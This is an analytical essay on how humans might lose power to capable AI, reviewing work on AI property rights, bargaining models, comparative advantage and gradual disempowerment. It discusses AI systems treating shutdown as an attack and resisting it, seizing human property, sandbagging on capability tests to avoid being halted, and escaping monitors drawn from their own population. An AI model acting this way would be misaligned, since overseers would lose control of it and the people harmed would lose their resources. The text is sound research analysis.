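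In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. It matters much less what the locals want, as long as they usually get it through trade. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, humans could live on what they owned. A Foresight Institute post with the same title quoted Hanson's forecast that this "retirement income" would buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

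In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson rejects a more ambitious ideal that the philosopher David Chalmers had described, which is to prove that AI systems and all their successors will keep benign values. Hanson considers it easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties, under legally enforced contracts. One reader objected that property is only a social convention, which later generations could presumably revise.

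If humans lived like the foreign retirees in Hanson's comparison, they would have more security than influence. Foreign retirees usually cannot vote, and humans in the same position could be disempowered under the definition used here even if nobody took their property. Retirees can also go home if the locals turn against them, but humans would have nowhere else to go.

### Why trade might pay better than attack

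Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that present law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is now its owner's property. If it pursues some goals of its own, the owner does better to replace it with a system whose goals fit more closely, and courts and police will back the owner. A capable AI system that expects this has reason to resist, and to see everyone who would side with the owner as a threat. Salib and Goldstein let each side either attack the other or leave it alone, and they count shutdown and retraining as human attacks. They assign these payoffs:

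| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between the two AI auditors. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if they had cooperated. Unlike cooperation between the auditors, cooperation here would be good for humans. Threatening AI systems with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

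A legal right not to be deleted would help only under narrow conditions. Suppose the law makes humans treat AI systems well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to the AI systems and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI systems then prefer obeying to attacking, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI systems alone, which would get humans 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no such arrangement exists, because giving AI systems the 1,000 they could get by attacking would leave humans with less than 3,000. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise they would profit from breaking.

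Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue when they are harmed. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does, but either could get 5 by cheating while the other keeps it. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the temptation. A court could enforce a contract to supply computing power in return for a new vaccine, but not one in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because whichever side won such a conflict would also control the court.

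One such trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so both do better by not attacking, provided neither knows in advance which trade will be the last.

This calculation values distant trades as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but it could also mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *γ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *γ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *γ* is above 0.9994. With the *γ* of 0.99 used earlier to illustrate Saklakov's formula, the series is worth only 300. The payoffs are arbitrary, so this does not refute the case for trade, but that case requires either valuable trades or very patient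 AI systems.

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Suppose a future of trade is worth 10,000 to each side. With the other payoffs unchanged, a side should trade if it thinks the chance that the other will trade is more than one in six. If trade is worth only 6,000, that chance must be more than one in two. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself help, because it would signal that humans intended to trade.

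They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the people in these studies had roughly equal abilities and could all offer each other something.

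### AI systems that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell. AI systems might buy land or chips from humans at first, but only until humans had sold them all. In the long run, the argument depends on human labour remaining valuable.

An AI system might hire humans even if it could do every job better than they can. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. It could maintain its servers better than any human, but any computation it spent on steering repair robots would not go towards finding primes. It might therefore hire humans to do the repairs and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. But if it were short of something humans need to stay alive, such as energy, it would do better to take the world's power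 supply and let humans starve. While such trade lasts, how much humans could demand from AI systems depends on humans' bargaining power.

Salib and Goldstein also make an exception for AI systems that could defeat humans with almost no losses and would gain nothing by trading with them. Rights would not restrain such a system, and might even help a weaker one become that powerful, because an AI system with money can buy chips, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on duties. An AI system might have to keep records of how it uses computing power, and the law might forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They would also refuse AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, since copies that coordinate easily could soon outnumber humans.

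They conclude that rights would reduce the danger overall, largely because in their model a moderately powerful AI system without rights is almost certain to attack. Someone who thinks such an attack is unlikely has less reason to let AI systems accumulate property. The model also treats all AI systems as one player, so it cannot show whether rivalry between them would protect humans.

### Assadi's argument from the fear of being next

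Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers an argument that depends on there being many AI systems but does not require humans to do any useful work. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His argument has four premises:

1. Many AI systems exist, with different abilities, and none can take everything by itself.
2. They own property and depend on others to respect it.
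3. If some of them seized what humans own, every AI system would fear being next.
4. That fear would cost them more than they gained from the seizure.

AI systems that understood this would leave human property alone even when they could easily take it, whether or not they liked humans. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it might expect to get more of them that way than from a risky revolution.

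The first premise depends on gradual progress. If one AI system surpassed the rest of civilisation within days, it would not need anyone else's trust. Assadi thinks there is only a 5–10% chance that AI systems will set off an explosion of progress by improving their own software, partly because the supply of chips would stay fixed while it happened. If he is wrong, property rights would protect humans much less. To support the second premise, he proposes giving AI systems property rights while they still have to work with humans, so that they come to depend on the existing legal system.

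Assadi supports the third and fourth premises by asking why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. People would fear for their own possessions, and there would be less to buy because others had stopped working and investing.

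His evidence for such a collapse is Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the confiscations were probably not the only cause. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who worked the farms and ran the factories. Seizing shares from humans who do no work might disrupt production much less.

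The comparison with Alaskans is also not very close. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that Alaskans are much like other Americans, who can easily imagine being in their place. Taking their wealth would also bring little gain, since a trillion dollars divided among all other Americans comes to about $3,000 each. Humans who still owned much of the world would be a far more tempting target.

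Assadi also argues that giving AI systems a right to wages would make companies work harder on alignment. A company could recover the cost of training an AI system only if the system chose to hand over its earnings, so the company would profit directly from aligning it. Without such rights, companies would have less incentive to work on alignment, because a revolt by badly aligned systems would harm everyone and each company would bear only a small part of that harm. Filan objected that if companies can train AI systems to give away their wages, property rights no longer seem very important. Assadi replied that the values of AI systems may drift over many generations, and that the law could protect humans once alignment no longer did.

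### Could AI systems draw a line at humans?

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because AI systems that could agree to rob only humans would have no reason to fear being robbed next. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such an agreement. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that humans never respected the property of dodos, or until fairly recently that of people from other cultures. Someone who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. AI systems could likewise respect only each other's property, especially if they could inspect one another's minds for trustworthiness. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power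 there despite the laws.

Assadi answers that animals lack rights mainly because they cannot understand an offer. In an example he borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, people would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if the ants could understand the offer. Humans understand trade, so AI systems could trade with them.

Slavery is a more serious objection, because enslaved people understood trade and promises. Slaveholders in the American South seized the labour of millions of people for generations, while their own land titles and contracts remained secure. They had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves, because the law used race to determine who could be enslaved. A group with enough force and a clear way to recognise its own members can rob outsiders and still keep order among themselves. AI systems could probably tell humans from AI systems at least as easily.

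Assadi's main reply is that AI systems would become obsolete too. Filan suggested on AXRP that AI systems could exclude anyone who did nothing useful. Assadi then described three kinds of AI system, each stronger than the last. The weakest do useful work today, but better ones will eventually replace them, leaving them with savings and nothing to sell. They would therefore oppose any rule that let others rob the useless. This is a good reply to a rule based on usefulness, but it works less well against a rule that singles out humans, because that rule would let obsolete AI systems keep their property.

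Some AI systems might be so capable that they would never risk becoming obsolete. Assadi argued that they might still need weaker systems, which could strike or demand higher wages if they saw the robbery of humans as a warning that they could be next. Filan replied that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could wreck their own data centres first. He added that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small models, so the victors would have to build new small models.

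He also denies that great differences in ability lead to robbery. Amazon has far more sophisticated software, contracts and organisation than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take the seller's cart. The comparison leaves out the state, which is stronger than Amazon and would punish it for stealing. Humans would have the seller's protection only if some authority could punish the strongest AI systems, and that authority might itself consist of AI systems.

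There is some historical evidence for both sides. Conquerors often let the people they defeated keep much of their property. For example, some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Mongols decided to tax the Chinese instead of turning their fields into pasture. Assadi considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of conquerors rationally taking everything. He stresses that the gap in technology there was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system.

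The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had adopted modern farming and made treaties with the United States. President Andrew Jackson's government took their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers and the wars with them became more costly. But the loss of trust spread only to other tribes and did not lead white Americans to rob each other, which is roughly what the critics would expect.

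Human behaviour is not encouraging either. Filan noted that if respecting the weak protected those who might later become weak, humans who expect to live among stronger AI systems would have a reason to stop killing pigs. Assadi replied that most people have never considered this, while AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming. He added that animals do not respect each other's lives, so they are not part of any mutual agreement.

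Assadi's case is strongest when the line between humans and AI systems is blurred. If AI systems join mixed organisations and own shares in the same companies as humans, seizing human property would also damage AI systems' property. Members of a mixed group might also have more in common with each other than with outsiders of their own kind. Assadi warns that giving AI systems no rights would sharpen the line, and he points to the Haitian revolution, after which the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French in the country.

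He also doubts that AI systems could coordinate perfectly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and a jointly built enforcer could contain a hidden back door. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could redesign themselves to be easier for others to verify.

A norm against seizing human property might break down even if most AI systems wanted to follow it. Filan supposed that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. Others might then see less reason not to do the same. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought that AI systems might police one another to protect the wider system. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

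### An illustration of when seizure pays

The following example uses invented numbers. Three AI systems hold 20 units of wealth each, and humans hold 40. The AI systems can take everything humans own and divide it equally, but any seizure destroys a share *d* of what the robbers take. If the AI systems continue to respect each other's property, each ends up with

20 + 40(1 − *d*)/3.

This is more than 20 unless the seizure destroys everything. If half is lost, for example, each AI system has about 26.7. So as long as order among the AI systems survives, they gain by robbing humans.

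Now suppose that it does not survive, and that two of the AI systems, picked at random, are certain to rob the third. The victim loses everything, and the other two divide whatever is not destroyed. Before anyone knows who the victim will be, each AI system expects to end up with

(20 + 40(1 − *d*)/3) × (1 − *d*/3).

This falls below 20 only if *d* is more than about 0.61. Each AI system has a one in three chance of ruin, but it is twice as likely to be one of the robbers. The second robbery mostly moves wealth from one AI system to another, so on average an AI system loses only its share of what is destroyed. Fear of being robbed next therefore protects humans only if robbery is very wasteful.

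If humans hold 10 units instead of 40, the threshold falls to about 0.31, because the AI systems would gain less from the first seizure but could lose just as much in the second. By this argument, humans are best protected when they own little compared with AI systems. That condition is not met today, since humans own nearly everything, but Assadi expects AI systems to control most property eventually.

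Deterrence also depends on whether the first seizure destroys wealth. Suppose human holdings are 40 and AI systems could take shares and land from idle humans without destroying anything. Each system would then have 33.3 after the first robbery. Even if the second robbery destroyed everything the victim owned, each system would still expect about 22.2, so the fear of being next would not deter them.

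The example also assumes that a breakdown of order is certain. If humans hold 10 and each seizure destroys half of what is taken, AI systems should hold back only if they think the chance of a breakdown is more than about 46%. If humans hold 40 and each seizure still destroys half, even a certain breakdown would not deter them.

Other assumptions in the example make robbery more attractive. The AI systems care only about their expected wealth, so they accept a large risk of ruin for a large enough prize. If they valued wealth by its square root, so that losing everything mattered more to them than gaining the same amount, the threshold with human holdings of 40 would fall from 0.61 to about 0.14. The example also leaves out future growth. If AI systems expected their wealth to multiply many times under a stable legal order, and a breakdown would end that growth, they could lose far more than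 everything humans own.

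## Human bargaining power as AI becomes more capable

AI systems that expect to grow rich under a stable legal order have a reason to obey its rules if breaking them would be punished. Courts, regulators and property law all rely on someone who can impose that punishment. Humans can easily do so now, because they run the power stations, make and repair the chips, and can cut off a data centre's electricity. If AI systems came to do most of this work themselves, humans would have much less to withhold and fewer ways to harm those systems.

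Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, studies this loss of leverage with a mathematical model. Mutualism is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. Many people hope that humans and AI will stay in such a relationship because each will need the other. Mohseni's argument against this has four premises:

1. Mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
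2. Humans are better off than before only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
4. AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned variants reliably suffer for it.

The first three premises imply that mutualism comes to depend on alignment as AI becomes more capable. Together with the fourth, they imply that it comes to depend on reliable sanctions against misaligned AI. The first premise is a definition. Mohseni derives the second and fourth from the model but assumes the third.

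### A voluntary bargain that leaves humans worse off

Mohseni compares what humans get from AI with two alternatives. The *no-interaction baseline* is what each party would have if the other did not exist, which for humans means life before AI. The *disagreement point* is what each party would have if they failed to reach a deal now. People accept any deal that is better for them than the disagreement point, even if it leaves them worse off than the baseline.

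Suppose a village has always fished in a bay. A company arrives with a fleet that could empty the bay, and offers the villagers jobs that pay less than they earned from fishing. If the villagers refuse, the fleet will fish anyway and leave them almost nothing to catch, so they take the jobs. Nobody has used force, and both sides prefer this deal to none, but the villagers would be better off if the fleet had never come.

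In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is

1 − exp(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises *s*. If *s* is 10, humans need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. The other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
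|---|---|
| *κ* | Capability: what the AI produces per unit of resources |
| *θ* | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| *α* | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to the human payoff rather than its own output |
| *δ* | Cost of conflict for humans: the fraction of their old payoff they lose if bargaining fails |
| *γ* | Cost of conflict for the AI: the fraction of its full output it loses if bargaining fails |

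Now suppose that *s* is 10 and that sustaining human labour and institutions takes 5% of all resources. Humans had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would lose half of it if bargaining failed, leaving them with 0.32. An AI that cares nothing for humans and has nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only the 5%, which gives them a payoff of 0.39. They would accept because this is better than no deal, even though it leaves them worse off than before AI.

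In the model, this can happen even if the AI produces nothing without humans, because bargaining power is a separate quantity that includes advantages such as patience and speed. An AI that dependent on humans seems unlikely to have strong bargaining power if humans act together, since a general strike would ruin it. Strong bargaining power is more plausible if humans compete with each other for the AI's business.

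### When trade is enough

Suppose instead that sustaining human labour and institutions takes 20% of resources. An AI that does not care about humans can work alone and produce *θκ*, or give humans a share *x* of at least 0.2 and produce *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains by paying them only if

*x* < 1 − *θ*.

Suppose an AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it can get without humans, and humans need at least 20% of that output to benefit from trade. If independence is 0.5, both sides benefit when humans receive between 20% and 50%. If independence is 0.85, the AI can get 85% alone and at most 80% with humans, so it has no reason to trade with them. Trade can therefore benefit both sides only while independence is below 0.8. Greater capability multiplies what the AI gets alone and what it gets with humans by the same factor, so it doesn't change this threshold. A vastly more capable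 AI would still trade with humans if it depended on them as much as before.

People might not be able to tell from their living standards that this point was near. With independence just below 0.8, humans receive at least 20% of resources and have a payoff of at least 0.86, well above the baseline. Just above 0.8, the AI stops giving humans a share, and if they lose half their old payoff when bargaining fails, their payoff drops to 0.32.

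Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI. The most it will concede then rises to 1 − *θ* + *γ*, where *γ* is the damage humans can do as a share of everything the AI could produce. If the AI is fully independent and *s* is 10, humans can get back to their old payoff only if *γ* is above 0.1. Even then, a strong bargainer might hold them to less. The threat must also be credible, although carrying it out would probably hurt humans too. Mohseni does not call this mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

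### Does leverage fall as capability rises?

The third premise is that AI will come to need humans less and that the damage humans can do to it will shrink relative to its output.

An AI system might prove theorems that no human can follow and still need people to replace a broken electrical transformer. Its dependence on humans would end only if AI could do all the work humans do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni grants that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the dependence might never end. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still requires humans.

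The claim about damage is easiest to support if humans can destroy only a fixed amount of output. If they can destroy 15 units, an AI that produces 100 units loses 15%, which is more than the 10% required, but one that produces 1,000 loses only 1.5%. Some kinds of damage, however, grow with the AI economy. Someone who can cut off power to a fifth of all data centres can stop roughly a fifth of AI output, however large that output is, at least until AI systems build their own power supply.

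The damage humans must be able to do also shrinks if AI makes them more productive. It has to exceed 1/*s* of the AI's output, so if *s* rises from 10 to 100, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. The threshold can't keep falling forever, because people need some minimum of land, food and energy. Still, humans could keep their leverage well after AI surpasses them at most intellectual work.

Law can add to human leverage by giving AI systems more to lose from conflict, but someone has to enforce it. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose support trade only while trading is worth more to an AI than cheating, and in Mohseni's model the gains from trade with humans disappear as the AI becomes independent. Laws could still bind AI systems after humans had lost their leverage only if another AI system enforced them or some internal constraint made AI systems comply, so humans would again be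 relying on alignment.

### How aligned an independent AI would have to be

Once humans have no leverage, only the AI's concern for them can keep them above the baseline. Suppose the AI is fully independent and holds nearly all the bargaining power. The weight it must then give to the human payoff is

*κ* / (*κ* + *s*/*e*),

where *e* is about 2.72. With *s* fixed at 10, the required weight is:

| Capability | If the AI's goal is insatiable | If the value of its goal does not grow with capability |
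|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.21 |

The requirement rises in the middle column because a more capable AI gives up more output when it leaves resources to humans. Leaving humans a tenth of all resources reduces output by one unit for an AI with capability 10 and by 100 units for an AI with capability 1,000, while the human benefit stays the same. Mohseni cautions that a number such as 0.96 is meaningful only relative to the units chosen for the two payoffs. The trend towards 1 holds for any fixed choice of units, but it depends on the AI having insatiable goals.

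Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of settings. An AI with insatiable goals needed a weight of at least 0.9 in about 42% of them. If the value of its goal did not grow with capability, it never needed that much. Trade alone was enough in about 37% of the combinations under either assumption. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose to test and are not probabilities.

Many AI systems might have goals that are easy to satisfy, such as finishing a report by Friday. These systems would have less reason to accumulate resources, so a few systems with insatiable goals could end up owning most AI wealth. The assumption of insatiable goals could therefore hold for the systems that own most of this wealth, even if most AI systems don't have such goals.

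Everything so far concerns the resources humans get, so humans could be above the baseline and still have no say in their future. Mohseni treats control separately, as the ability to correct the AI. Let *c* be the weight humans give to control, *ρ* the probability that they use full control to correct the AI, and *g* the value of the AI's goal to it, which cannot exceed 1. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, the AI must have an alignment of at least

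*ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*).

If *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 when *ρ* is 0.5 and about 0.64 when *ρ* is 0.9. The more likely humans are to correct an AI, the more it must care about them to let them do it. This result does not require insatiable goals, so it is probably the paper's most relevant result for disempowerment.

### Why misaligned variants could spread

An AI that leaves resources to humans has fewer for itself. If AI variants grow in proportion to what they keep, those that leave less to humans will outgrow those that leave more unless something stops them. Suppose that aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to humans and misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant 30% of the time and take half of what it has, its expected loss is 15%. This is more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. If monitors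 catch it only 15% of the time, the expected loss falls to 7.5% and misaligned variants take over.

The result is less stable if the monitors come from the same AI population, because some will be misaligned and fail to report. Suppose detection starts at 30% and falls in proportion to the share of misaligned systems. If less than a third of the population is misaligned, misaligned variants still die out. Above a third, detection is too weak and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) also treats mutualism between humans and AI as conditional on governance.

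Sanctions, as Mohseni uses the term, include a developer retiring a model and customers abandoning it. Both are common now, so the fourth premise is not yet discouraging. It becomes more discouraging if AI systems come to own the companies, choose the suppliers and train their own successors.

Mohseni also argues that one well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect humans. If one AI system supports humans, every other system that cares about them benefits without contributing, so the systems that care less leave the support to those that care most. The supporting systems then grow more slowly, and the human share eventually falls to the break-even level or below if any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. This counts against the hope that ten aligned systems among a hundred could protect humanity. But the model does not let a generous AI save now to give more later or spend its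 resources on restraining the others, and a far-sighted aligned system might do both.

### Stopping before leverage runs out

If humans expect to lose their leverage, they may want to halt AI development while they still can. They may do so even when continuing could benefit both sides, because they have little reason to believe a more capable AI's promise to treat them well if it could later break that promise without penalty. In one of Mohseni's examples, such wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the situations tested when the AI cared nothing for humans. They occurred in 86% when the alignment weight was 0.8, because humans already had a better deal and more to lose, and disappeared at 0.998. A binding commitment could also prevent them, and humans would get better terms by securing it early.

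Humans also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has an incentive to perform badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. If evaluators catch 30% of the AIs that hide their ability, an AI benefits from hiding whenever the resulting loss is less than 70% of what it gains by continuing. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

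### Does competition among AI systems restore leverage?

Most of the model treats all AI systems as one bargaining party. In a multipolar world, they might compete for human workers and offer better terms. Mohseni considers a case in which several AI systems bid for human help that only one can have. They raise their offers until humans receive 1 − *θ*, the full value of their contribution. If independence (*θ*) is 0.5, humans get half of all resources. If it is 0.95, they get at most 5%, which leaves them with a payoff of 0.39 when *s* is 10. Competition gives humans a larger share, but that share still shrinks as AI systems need human help less.

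This calculation assumes that AI systems care only about how much they produce. If evenly matched systems were also fighting each other, humans could still win large concessions because human support could decide which side wins.

Competition can also make human threats more effective. Suppose that humans own ten units of wealth, that each of ten AI systems can seize one unit, and that humans can destroy five units in retaliation. An AI system that acts alone gains one unit and loses five, so it is deterred. If all ten act together, they gain ten and lose five. Human threats can therefore deter each AI system from acting alone but fail to deter all of them from acting together. Treating AI systems as one party is about right if they can coordinate, but otherwise it underestimates human bargaining power.

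Humans also compete with each other. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they will undercut one another until each receives only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. This happens no matter how much the AI needs what they supply. A group keeps its leverage only if the AI has no other supplier, as might be the case with the owners of the most advanced chip factories.

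In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls computing and its supply chain. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment weight of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline when independence is only 0.5. Mohseni assumes that this group has a weaker bargaining position and would suffer more in a conflict, which accounts for the gap. Governments that control chips may have leverage over AI, but other people benefit only if those governments treat them well.

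### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. His argument rests on *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less value in other work to do it than anyone else would. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour. A human doctor can do only $200 worth of medical work in that hour, but has no more valuable work to do. Using the computing power for engineering and the human for medicine produces $2,200, so the doctor keeps the job despite producing only a fifth as much medical work as the AI could.

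The argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit humans. Smith thinks computing power could be such a limit, since people don't need chips to think. Energy and land are different, because people need them too. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but the land and care they needed had become more valuable for other purposes. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that he considers good jobs possible, not guaranteed, and calls for laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

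Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a less favourable result for workers, using a formal model in which computing power grows without limit. AI eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on, because a fixed number of humans could not keep up with the rest of the economy. Wages then cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker. Smith expects that cost to keep rising as society gets richer and finds better uses for AI, but in Restrepo's model it settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow.

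Even good wages would not give workers much leverage. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second and that total computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴. All human brains together would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total, and a general strike would have almost no effect. Comparative advantage means that humans add something to what AI produces, but in Mohseni's model, trade keeps them above their baseline only if that addition is worth more than the share of resources they need.

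Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. A small group could always set up a zone without AI and live as people did before, so workers in the wider economy must earn at least what they would in that zone. In Mohseni's terms, humans can always return to their no-interaction baseline. Restrepo acknowledges that wages could fall below their pre-AI level if land, energy or other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds that total income from wages and these resources would still rise. People who owned no land could still lose, and landowners would gain only while AI systems respected their property.

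### Would an AI that does not need humans leave them alone?

Matthew Barnett (2024) thinks losing influence could also make humans safer, as he explains in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to attack them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them. Similarly, as humans became less important, AI systems would find it easier to harm them but would gain less by doing it.

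People also kill wild animals unintentionally, for example by clearing forests. Barnett expects humans to fare better than those animals. Like Assadi, he points to humans' ability to make agreements and to AI systems' own fear of being overtaken. He adds that humans might keep up by enhancing their abilities.

The comparison with hunter-gatherers is less reassuring about what humans would keep. Farmers and states wanted hunter-gatherers' land even when they had no reason to fear them, and took most of it. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that humans would keep what they have if AI could get everything it wants without taking it. But an AI with insatiable goals would want those resources too, and could get them without a war by outbidding humans for land and energy.

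A critic in the discussion of Barnett's essay suggests that AI systems could extort humans by demanding payment for not attacking. Both sides would prefer the payment to a fight. As the AI systems came to have less to lose from a fight, they could demand more, until humans had nothing left. Barnett replies that humans would still be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much larger. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this claim.

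A larger economy helps humans only if the growth reaches them. In the earlier example, where humans received 5% of resources and a payoff of 0.39, the AI's output could grow a thousandfold without changing that payoff. But if *s* doubled from 10 to 20, the same 5% would return their payoff to 0.63. Barnett's claim therefore depends on whether technology increases what people can do with a small share faster than AI systems reduce that share.

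Barnett does not expect the gains to come from wages, which he warns could fall too low to live on (*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, 2025). *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) nevertheless predicts that most people will be much better off, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. It was published by Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automation. People who live on investments can't go on strike, so they would need some other way to make AI-run companies keep paying them.

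## How competition can disempower humans without any coalition

People who live on investments would normally look to the state to make companies keep paying them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would stay on their side, because governments, like companies, treat people well partly because they need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue from five premises that humans could lose their influence even if no AI system ever rebels or conspires:

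1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because none of them can work without human labour and thought.
2. AI can replace that labour and thought in nearly every role.
3. Organisations that keep humans in those roles lose out to organisations that do not.
4. Once economies, cultures and states need people less, people have less power over them, and the results move away from what people want.
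5. Losses in one of the three speed up losses in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people would end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. It is hard to judge how much being needed protects people, because nobody has ever seen a large economy or state that could do without them.

### When companies, cultures and governments need people less

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI systems did the work, the money would go to whoever owned them, and companies would have less reason to produce what everyone else wants. This could start before AI can do a given job. Students and employers who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to invest in training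 for it, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes it more attractive to replace them with AI.

Culture has protected people less obviously, because ideas and customs have always needed human followers, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it harms the people who believe it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality named Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 405B now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

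*Memetic Capture* (2026) says disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people get the values they bring to politics and regulation. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites dates from 2014, which is too early to settle the question.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position, especially if it also had automated police. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff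 their government, so Norway does not show what would happen if a state did not need its citizens for any of these things.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not correct the economy, and public opinion may not correct the state, because influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape policy and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays the money to its citizens, they keep their income but now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

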